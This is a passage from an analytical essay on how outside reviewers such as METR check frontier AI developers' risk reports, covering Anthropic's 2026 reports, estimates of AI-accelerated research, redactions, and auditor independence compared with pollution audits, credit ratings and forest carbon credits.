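The recommendation is sensible, because the original review shows what Anthropic could establish without METR's help. Suppose in the invented example a reviewer tells the developer that its 8% success rate is too low and should be 10%. The developer agrees, and its estimate of added damage rises from $280 million to $400 million a year. The new estimate is probably better, but if the reviewer publishes only an approval of the revised report, readers will think the two organisations arrived at 10% separately, when the reviewer suggested it and the developer accepted.

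The more of a reviewer's advice a developer takes, the more the reviewer is assessing its own work, and it is unlikely to criticise a method it recommended a month earlier. Publishing both versions doesn't remove this problem, but it lets outsiders see who made which judgements and when the exchange achieved little, as in May, when the expected changes were not enough to alter the verdict.

When a review is updated to cover changes the developer is expected to make, it describes a report that the public can't read until the developer publishes it. METR promised a further update if the final text differed in ways that affected its opinions. The verifier of an agreed risk model would also need to compare the final text with what it reviewed, because an edit made after the review could alter a scenario or a threshold.

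### The August report and the October review

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published its next risk report, which is 186 pages long and covers February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes the main changes. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revised its earlier assessment of known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

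Anthropic had not noticed the gap, so a reviewer who relied on its written description of its safeguards would have approved an inaccurate description. Somebody had to test the filter or examine its records to find the gap.

Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D as "low", but with less conviction than before because models had saturated its best tests. The commentary treats that rating as unchanged, although the claim METR reviewed in May was that the risk was "very low".

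Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic's safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, uses a doubling as an early-warning threshold. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post about the August report, quotes the threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

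Outside review of the report was not automatic. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested a review but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

METR published its fourth review on 20 October. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. This is the same combination as in May. When a reviewer rejects a developer's argument but accepts its conclusion, the conclusion depends on the reviewer's other evidence. Outsiders then need to check that evidence as well as the developer's, and doing so became much harder in November.

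### How METR estimated the speed of progress

On 5 November METR published two reports on Anthropic. In one, a review, METR agreed that the risk from automated R&D had been low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The other assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. For this assessment METR judged Anthropic's argument and also used the company's internal data to make its own estimate, much as the builder of a challenger model would.

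METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its description of the evidence at length. METR saw:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amounts that AI agents spent on them;
- historical data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms and on the computing power used for training;
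- staff numbers, and records of which people had contributed to which advances;
- the amount of code that staff produced and the company's spending on AI agents;
- internal surveys, forecasts and analyses of how much AI was helping.

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. These covered a wide range of topics set beforehand, excluding especially sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share.

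Two Anthropic researchers collected data for METR, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. METR believes they know more than anyone else at the company about measuring this acceleration. METR would have struggled to make sense of the data without them, but because they were involved, its estimate and Anthropic's own could share mistakes.

The main calculation uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research organisation Epoch AI. The index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so analysts can compare models released over several years even if no single test suits them all. METR divided the rate at which Anthropic's models rose on this index after October 2025 by the rate before it. A hypothetical increase from 10 points a year to 19 would give a ratio of 1.9.

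METR's actual estimate was also 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate implies that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two at the earlier pace.

Using all the evidence it had seen, METR then estimated that progress on well-specified tasks in October 2026 was around twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. This range is appropriately wider than the confidence interval, which covers uncertainty in the growth rates on the index but not the possibility that the index is a poor measure of what the models can do.

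uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's summary, gives reasons why the estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too high because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. If a more typical rate for those years would have been 20% higher, for example, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and because the index had sometimes understated the effect of new models in the real world.

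The choice of October 2025 as the dividing line also deserves a check, because analysts who choose a date after seeing where a noisy series seems to bend tend to exaggerate the bend. A verifier would want to know who chose the date and when, and whether moving it three months earlier or later gives a similar ratio.

METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, because research usually brings diminishing returns and depends on growing amounts of computing power. By the end, most of those who worked on the project had come to believe that the pace had roughly doubled, though the staff still disagreed. Because this result went against the team's expectations, it is less likely to reflect wishful thinking.

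### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

A faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI is doing the research, because Anthropic might have hired more people or bought more computers. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI but called this figure very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

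Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of their own gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because an individual's gain is not the company's. The two figures can even both be right. Suppose that people's own work accounts for 55% of the time it takes to develop a model and that waiting for experiments accounts for the other 45%. If AI makes people 12 times as fast but does nothing for the waiting, the new development time is

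0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.50

or about half of what it was. A twelvefold gain for each employee would then only double the pace of the company.

Anthropic staff told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers and seldom contributed on its own, although METR saw signs that independent contributions would soon matter more. METR estimated that Anthropic's research was moving about twice as fast, even though it was not fully automated. METR had found that the February report left out this scenario.

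### Why Anthropic's own figures differ

Anthropic had published several measures of the same development in the months before METR's assessment.

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | How much faster AI makes its research | Significantly faster, but less than 2 times |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, August | The share of R&D work that Claude leads | 26% |
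| Anthropic's technical document on Claude Opus 5.5, September | Speed-up | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's technical document on Claude Haiku 5.5 | Acceleration, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR, November | Growth on the index, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, November | Overall judgement about well-specified tasks | About 2 times (perhaps 1.3 to 3) |

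Unlike the other measures, the Automation Index measures the share of work that Claude leads. Anthropic built it from internal work records, and counts Claude as leading a task when it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The index could be 26% with no change in the pace of research if Claude took as long over its tasks as people had. Converting the index into a speed-up would also require knowing which tasks were holding up the rest.

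The gap between 1.7 and 1.9 exists because METR included the latest unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out the explanation that Anthropic made one jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise progressed at the old rate. He points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue for that explanation.

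Outsiders could not have made this correction because they did not know how the unreleased models scored, so it shows what access adds to a review. It also shows how quickly a risk report goes out of date. Anthropic's August report covered the period to the end of July, and at least two of the three models finished training after that. Anthropic could therefore have been right in August that its research was moving less than twice as fast, even if METR was also right in November that the pace had doubled.

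### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's review from the same day was more cautious, calling this plausible.

The benchmark estimate can't settle the matter, because a doubling falls well inside the interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The answer also depends on what the threshold means. Of the 0.9 by which progress had sped up, METR attributed about 80% to AI:

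0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

On that reading, AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before October 2025, which is less than a doubling. But the threshold refers to the pace before AI assistance, and programmers were already using AI in 2024 and 2025. Suppose, as an invention, that AI was already making Anthropic's research 20% faster in that period. The full effect of AI would then be

1.72 × 1.2 ≈ 2.1

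which is over the threshold. The decision turns on an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have progressed years ago without help from AI, and nobody measured that at the time.

Anthropic wrote this threshold and would ordinarily judge for itself whether it had crossed it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied the day METR published. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research but it was hard to say by how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood under the policy, along with new safety and security measures, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group Says* (2026).

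That analysis can add to METR's if Anthropic states how it defines the pace before AI assistance and which causes of acceleration count towards the threshold. A new ratio alone will not help readers tell whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

### What readers of the November assessment could not see

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

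Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's public report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR says that every redaction that mattered to its conclusions is covered in this table or explained elsewhere in the report. Some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. The table below lists the main publicly known gaps.

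| Subject | What METR could publish | What readers can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The data METR used | A summary by category | The detailed description |
| The pace of progress | The ratio of 1.9 and its interval, with scores for unreleased models | More detailed estimates of the acceleration |
| Obstacles to further progress | That METR found no significant ones for the next 12 months | The analysis of each obstacle |
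| Overall risk | METR's conclusions and how sure it is of them | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

The missing analysis of obstacles may be the most serious gap. METR looked for obstacles in algorithms, computing power and data that might slow Anthropic down within a year, and found no evidence of significant ones. But its view changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and METR said it was not confident in its current assessment. Readers can't tell what changed METR's view, or whether more documents might have changed it again.

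Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers advance. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. But he said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice, but said the company was still weighing the arguments.

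Neither reason would stop Anthropic from showing the 100 pages to a second reviewer under the same confidentiality terms. Mowshowitz proposes that the US Congress ask for the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. A second group of experts might therefore reach a different conclusion from the same documents without either group having made a mistake.

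Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it is allowed to publish only part of its case, and that the full case is stronger. That may be true, but METR itself describes the evidence as ambiguous, which is a reason not to assume that the documents readers can't see support the conclusion more strongly than the ones they can.

Outsiders can still calculate the rate of progress from released models and check whether it is compatible with METR's interval. A figure near 1.7 would be compatible, but so would many others. If Anthropic later releases Models 2, 3 and 4, outsiders can test them and compare the scores with those METR used. This back-test would also be imperfect, because the released versions may differ from those METR assessed.

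NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. In October, METR had published a list of questions about AI research that it thought the public needed answered, and it organised its conclusions around them. Setting the questions before the results come out is good practice, but METR published the list two months into its work at Anthropic, so the list offers less protection than a plan registered at the start.

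### One process for four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, rather than waiting for each company to write a risk report and then reviewing it. METR used the same assessment window for all four, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, which makes comparisons fairer. Otherwise, a company assessed in March would look worse than one assessed in January simply because its models were newer.

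The companies let METR test internal models, read the reasoning the models write before they answer, and review non-public evidence. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public report, but they had no editorial control over that report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR also surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI at work, a much broader base than one company's internal survey.

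This procedure avoids one weakness of the reviews, because METR chose the questions and did not have to follow the structure of a developer's argument. The private reports also let each company correct factual errors before publication. But outsiders saw only the public report, so they can't compare it with the four private ones to see what the companies declined to disclose. They can make that kind of comparison for METR's May review, because both versions are available to them.

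### Which verification questions did METR answer?

METR's reviews mostly addressed validation. In May it found that Anthropic's evidence and reasoning were not good enough to support the conclusion. It also identified a missing scenario, which is among the hardest faults for a developer to find in its own work. The November assessment went further and estimated one of the quantities the argument depends on. But METR assessed an argument made in words, and nobody has shown how a given speed-up changes the probability of a catastrophe, so that step would depend on judgement even if the speed-up were measured perfectly.

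METR could only partly determine whether the risk model had been applied correctly. It compared Anthropic's summary of the survey with the answers and found the miscounted answer. It could not establish that Anthropic had supplied every relevant record, and in November it knew that Anthropic had held some back. The eleven-month gap in the classifier also shows that a developer can describe a safeguard carefully in writing and be wrong without knowing it.

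METR did not settle whether the risk was acceptable. A reviewer can agree that a risk is "very low" without saying how low it should be, and a regulator could not enforce "very low" as a limit. The threshold for acceleration is more precise, but Anthropic chose it. Crossing it is a warning about the pace of research and does not measure the harm people would have to accept.

No other organisation has publicly checked METR's judgement against the unredacted evidence. In the November assessment, METR therefore had the role of the auditor in the invented example, and no organisation had the role of the verifier.

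## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Readers of METR's November assessment have to trust its judgement about evidence they can't see, so it matters what METR would lose by displeasing Anthropic. The same concern applies to accountants, credit raters and pollution inspectors. In most of those markets, the company being assessed chooses its assessor, pays the fee and can hire a different one next year.

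### When a lenient report benefits both sides

Jean Tirole set out the standard analysis in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). A principal, such as a regulator, relies on a supervisor, such as an auditor, to report on an agent, such as a developer. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the agent wants to hide. In Tirole's model, the supervisor can't forge evidence but can conceal it by reporting that it found nothing. If the agent gains more from the concealment than the supervisor loses, the two can make a side deal that leaves both better off at the principal's expense.

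The deal need not involve a bribe. The developer might offer follow-up contracts, which cost it more than they are worth to the auditor. In simplified form, a deal is possible when

k × G > p × L + R

G is what the developer gains from a lenient report, and k is the share of that gain it can pass on to the auditor. On the other side, p is the chance of exposure, L is what the auditor would lose if exposed, and R is any reward the auditor gives up by not reporting the truth.

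Suppose in the invented example that an estimate of $248 million instead of $280 million lets the developer release its system earlier and gain $20 million. The developer can pass on a quarter of that, or $5 million, to the auditor through follow-up contracts. The auditor has a 5% chance of being exposed and losing $40 million in business, so its expected cost is $2 million. Any favour worth between $2 million and $5 million to the auditor therefore benefits both. Each row of this table shows one change to the arrangement.

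| Change | Most the auditor can gain | Auditor's expected cost | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $2 million | Yes |
| A second reviewer raises the chance of exposure to 15% | $5 million | $6 million | No |
| An outside body awards the contracts, so only 5% of the gain can reach the auditor | $1 million | $2 million | No |
| A regulator pays a $4 million bonus for proof that the system exceeds the tolerance | $5 million | $6 million | No |
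| Slightly exceeding the tolerance brings a small fine instead of a delay, so leniency is worth only $6 million | $1.5 million | $2 million | No |

The bonus works well in Tirole's model because the supervisor can't forge evidence. In an AI risk model, most of the disputed values are judgements, so an auditor who earns $4 million for a high estimate has a reason to exaggerate. The last row matters because a strict limit at $250 million makes a small concession extremely valuable to a developer just above it, while penalties that rise gradually with the estimate leave less to bargain over.

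Auditors can drift towards a client's view without noticing, whereas the inequality describes collusion as a calculation. Max Bazerman and colleagues argued in 1997 and 2002 that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If this were the only reason auditors side with clients, changing the payments would achieve little.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

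In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a change of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential for pollution had needed a yearly audit since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who sent the readings to the factory and the state regulator.

Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants that reported a payment gave their auditors about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $500 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees.

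The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 plants kept the old system, and a random draw placed the other 233 under a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
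- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also ran back-checks at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors or the regulator. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but only 41% did in the back-checks. Auditors put 73% of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

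A false reading just under the limit attracts less attention than one far below it. The agreed estimate of $248 million against a $250 million tolerance resembles such a reading, although a single result proves nothing. A verifier who found that eight of ten agreed models gave estimates within 5% of the tolerance would have good reason to investigate.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Duflo and colleagues also found that audit firms working under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system. Different incentives therefore changed what the same firms reported, which is evidence against the view that personal closeness makes honest reporting impossible.

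About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear from accurate reports, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off utilities at about one plant in ten.

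The experiment can't show which part of the reform produced these results, because every plant in the new system got a randomly assigned auditor, central payment and back-checks together. The accuracy bonus began a year later, for the whole group at once. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that it improved reporting further, but the bonus wasn't randomized.

They also argue that each part depends on the others. Without back-checks, a plant could still pay its randomly assigned auditor on the side. If plants could choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business despite the back-checks. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, an auditor might not measure at all. So a government that adopted only central payment could not rely on this experiment to predict an 80% fall in false reports.

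The result is also difficult to apply to AI. The colleges could return to the same chimney and repeat the measurement with the same instruments. A verifier can similarly rerun a hacking benchmark, but nobody can measure the $280 million again. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

### Credit ratings and the choice of the most favourable estimate

Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors in mortgage bonds relied on credit-rating agencies, which estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and had no quick check like the one in Gujarat. Agencies had once charged the investors who used their ratings, but since the 1970s most had charged the issuers selling the bonds. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most favourable. It could also study an agency's model to find the riskiest mix of mortgages that would still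 earn the top rating.

The official US inquiry into the crisis reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. This alone doesn't show that payment corrupted the ratings, because many people with nothing to gain from the bonds also misjudged the housing market.

Comparisons between raters are better evidence, and Duflo and colleagues cite two from 2011. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex bonds more accurately than the team that handled new business. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

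Shopping for a rating can bias the result even if every agency is honest. Suppose three auditors give independent estimates of added damage in the invented example, all centred on the true $280 million, with a standard deviation of $40 million. If the developer sees all three estimates and hires the auditor with the lowest, the published estimate will average about $246 million, which is under the tolerance. If the standard deviation is $80 million, it will average about $212 million. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in 2009 that this bias grows with the complexity of the asset, because honest raters disagree more about complex assets. AI risk models produce wide disagreement, so the choice of auditor could matter more for them than for most bonds.

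In 2008 New York's attorney general got the main credit rating agencies to charge for preliminary work, so that they would be paid even if the issuer then chose another agency. Issuers could still choose the agency that offered the highest rating. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain new bonds, but the final law only asked the financial regulator to study the idea, and the regulator never adopted it.

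### Forest carbon projects and the baseline nobody can observe

Forest carbon projects sell credits for preventing deforestation. Each project forecasts how much forest would be lost without it, called the baseline, and earns credits for the difference between the baseline and the actual loss. If the baseline is 1,000 hectares and 400 are lost, the project earns credits for 600. But if only 450 hectares would have been lost without the project, it saved only 50 of the 600 hectares it was credited for.

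For years, project developers built these baselines with methods approved by Verra, which runs the largest register of voluntary carbon credits, and then hired auditors to check them. The methods let developers make some choices, such as which region to use for comparison. Buyers wanted cheap credits with an auditor's approval, so nobody in the transaction lost money from a high baseline. An AI developer gains in the same way if it overstates how much crime there was before its system arrived.

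*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West et al., *Science*, 2023) tested the baselines of 26 projects in six countries. For each project, the researchers combined similar unprotected areas into a comparison area and used its forest loss to estimate what would have happened without the project. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. Eighteen had enough information for an estimate of their credits. Those projects expected to generate 89 million credits by 2020, but the study attributed only about 5.4 million, or 6%, to real reductions in emissions.

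Edward Mitchard and colleagues published a rebuttal the same year, arguing that the comparison areas did not face the same pressures as the projects and that the global satellite data were poorly suited to measuring forest loss in some of these places. Verra also objected to the comparison areas. Mitchard had an interest in the outcome because he had co-founded a company that maps forests for the carbon market, but these are reasonable objections to a study of this kind. West and colleagues stood by their findings.

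Other evidence suggests that the projects did reduce deforestation. In 2022, Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues compared 40 projects with similar forest elsewhere and estimated that the projects cut deforestation by 47% in their first five years. But a project can reduce deforestation and still sell far too many credits if its baseline is too high. The exact share of worthless credits is still disputed, partly because even researchers with no credits to sell get very different answers depending on which comparison areas they choose. Developers had similar freedom, and a higher baseline gave them more credits to sell.

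In November 2023 Verra introduced a method that takes most of this choice away from developers. Verra forecasts deforestation for a whole country or province, and a risk map determines each project's share. The auditor no longer has to decide whether the project chose a fair comparison region. Two incentives for inflated credits remain, because Verra earns a fee on the credits it issues and developers can look for places where the map overstates the risk.

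A neutral body could do the same for AI by setting the 200 groups, 10 attacks and 5% success rate for every developer. That would stop developers from negotiating their own baselines and make their models easier to compare. Developers and auditors would still have to estimate uplift, and an error in the common baseline would affect every model.

### Who pays Anthropic's assessors?

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangements with METR and Accenture meet these conditions to different degrees.

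METR takes no payment for its assessments, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access to models and tokens, the units developers use to charge for their models. Most of its money comes from donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026). Donors include Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, and METR says it refuses money from the companies whose models it evaluates and from their employees.

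Accenture, a consulting company, will evaluate Anthropic's models through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly but says funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic has therefore already conceded the main objection to the deal, which is that the developer pays its own evaluator. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic plans to try different funding arrangements with different evaluators until a system of pooled or government funding exists.

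On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking that independent evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the first condition, because Anthropic had already announced a commercial partnership in which about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its Claude models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

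Accenture's size may not be enough to make it independent of Anthropic. Even all of Anthropic's $1 billion in fees would be small compared with Accenture's annual revenue of around $70 billion. But size didn't protect Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. The $52 million that Enron paid Andersen in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit, was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. However, Enron was one of the largest clients of Andersen's Houston office, so the people who handled the account had much more to lose than the firm as a whole. To judge Accenture's independence, outsiders would need to know how Faculty's managers earn their bonuses and whether Accenture's sales staff have any say in the evaluation.

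### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, and considers social ties the most serious reason. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accounting firm would normally treat a close personal relationship with the people under audit as a conflict of interest. SE Gyges also doubts that an organisation with about 35 employees can check a company with thousands, and points out that the free tokens METR receives would otherwise cost a great deal.

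The financial argument is less direct. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, under an earlier name, funded the research centre that METR split off from. According to SE Gyges, METR has mostly ended that connection, but it recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded.

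A widely read post by the writer Kevin Bass alleges that METR ultimately relies on the Anthropic shares of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Protos says in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* that it has not checked this claim. Moskovitz says that his shares are all in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive has said that the organisation did not receive them.

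The best reply is METR's published record. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's case on automated research was inadequate, and in November that the company had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. An assessor that wanted to please Anthropic would probably have published neither finding. Anthropic also can't cut off METR's donations, so a donor's investment in the company gives Anthropic no direct way to punish a critical report. Many of these donors give because they worry about AI risk, so they might well welcome bad news.

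The record is good evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic in public. It doesn't show what METR's staff decided not to investigate, or whether they gave Anthropic the benefit of the doubt when the evidence was ambiguous. METR's reviews have so far agreed that the risk was low. That may be correct, but a friendly reviewer could also criticise the method and accept the conclusion. The test that Strobl and Xia applied to credit ratings would help. An assessor without METR's social and financial ties could read the same unredacted evidence and reach its own conclusion. Outsiders could then see how often the two disagree and in which direction.

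METR could address the funding problem by refusing money that comes through Coefficient Giving, and the friendships by excluding staff with close ties from the work on Anthropic. It would find it much harder to do without the access Anthropic gives it, which is the main thing Anthropic can withdraw.

### Auditors who want to be invited back

An auditor who earns nothing from a developer can still fear losing the developer's cooperation. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

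METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report on their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit to OpenAI, after they had pointed out gaps. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

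This is the clearest evidence that access can influence an unpaid assessor. The motive was partly to serve the public, since an investigation that frightened other companies might leave the public with less information about the next incident. But a developer benefits from softer wording whatever the reason, and readers can't tell how much it was softened.

Reuters also reports that developers and evaluators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would protect trade secrets but make evaluators more dependent on the developer they assess. An organisation that can assess only one developer loses all its access if that developer shuts it out, while one that assesses four loses a quarter. If the ban applied only to individual staff, an organisation could still send separate teams to several companies.

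### Which remedy fixes which problem?

The usual remedies change different parts of the relationship between a developer and its auditor.

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The developer no longer controls the auditor's fee | The developer may still choose the auditor and control access |
| Random assignment | A reputation for leniency no longer wins work | The few qualified auditors may all have similar ties |
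| Rotation | A new auditor may find its predecessor's mistakes | Leniency can still attract the next client |
| Back-checks | A false report is more likely to come to light | Nobody can directly measure most of the disputed values |
| Liability | A negligent report costs the auditor more | The harm may far exceed what the auditor can pay |

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled fund that would both select and pay assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so a company that spends $100 billion would pay $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start it. That would be quick, but the Forum represents the developers. If its members could appoint the fund's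 managers or withhold the next year's contributions, they would still collectively control the choice and payment of their assessors.

Random assignment needs more auditors than AI has. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 firms audited the plants. If only four organisations can assess a frontier AI system, and two have conflicts of interest with its developer, the draw is between the remaining two. A fund could spend some of its money training new assessors, who would probably do worse work at first.

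Rotation has the weakest support in this evidence. Gujarat already limited an audit firm to three years at the same plant, and 29% of readings were still false. An auditor who had to leave one plant could use a reputation for leniency to win work at another. Frequent changes would also take up a lot of time in AI, where an assessor may need months to understand a developer's internal data. Koivula and Tlaie's plan includes rotation, but the fund would choose the next assessor, so leniency towards one developer would not help an assessor win the next assignment.

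Back-checks would cost relatively little in AI because there are few audits. In the example where a lenient auditor can gain $5 million, a 5% chance of exposure deters it only if exposure costs more than $100 million. At 20%, the rate of back-checks in Gujarat, the threshold falls to $25 million, and a verifier could check every major AI audit instead of one in five. But a back-check of expert judgement is much less precise than one of a chimney's emissions. Small panels of experts often disagree by chance, so a rule that cut auditors' pay for every disagreement would punish honest ones too. It would be fairer to base pay on results that a second reviewer can reproduce, such as benchmark scores, and on whether the auditor recorded every test.

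Liability lets people harmed by an auditor's negligence recover money from the auditor. It would work best for ordinary failures, such as approving a filter that nobody had tested. It is weaker for catastrophes, because the damages could far exceed the auditor's funds. The $71 million that METR raised in six months, for example, would cover about 0.25% of a $28 billion disaster. Compulsory insurance would increase the amount available and give the insurer its own reason to check the auditor's work. A court would also struggle to decide whether an estimate was negligent, since a disaster can happen after an honest estimate of 1%. If no disaster happens, a careless estimate can go unpunished for decades.

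None of these remedies gives an auditor the right to return after a critical report. Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, a developer that joined voluntarily could still refuse to admit the fund's chosen assessor, although it would have to do so openly. By contrast, the law lets bank supervisors examine a bank's models without an invitation, even after a critical report.

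## What happened when banks' own risk models set their capital?

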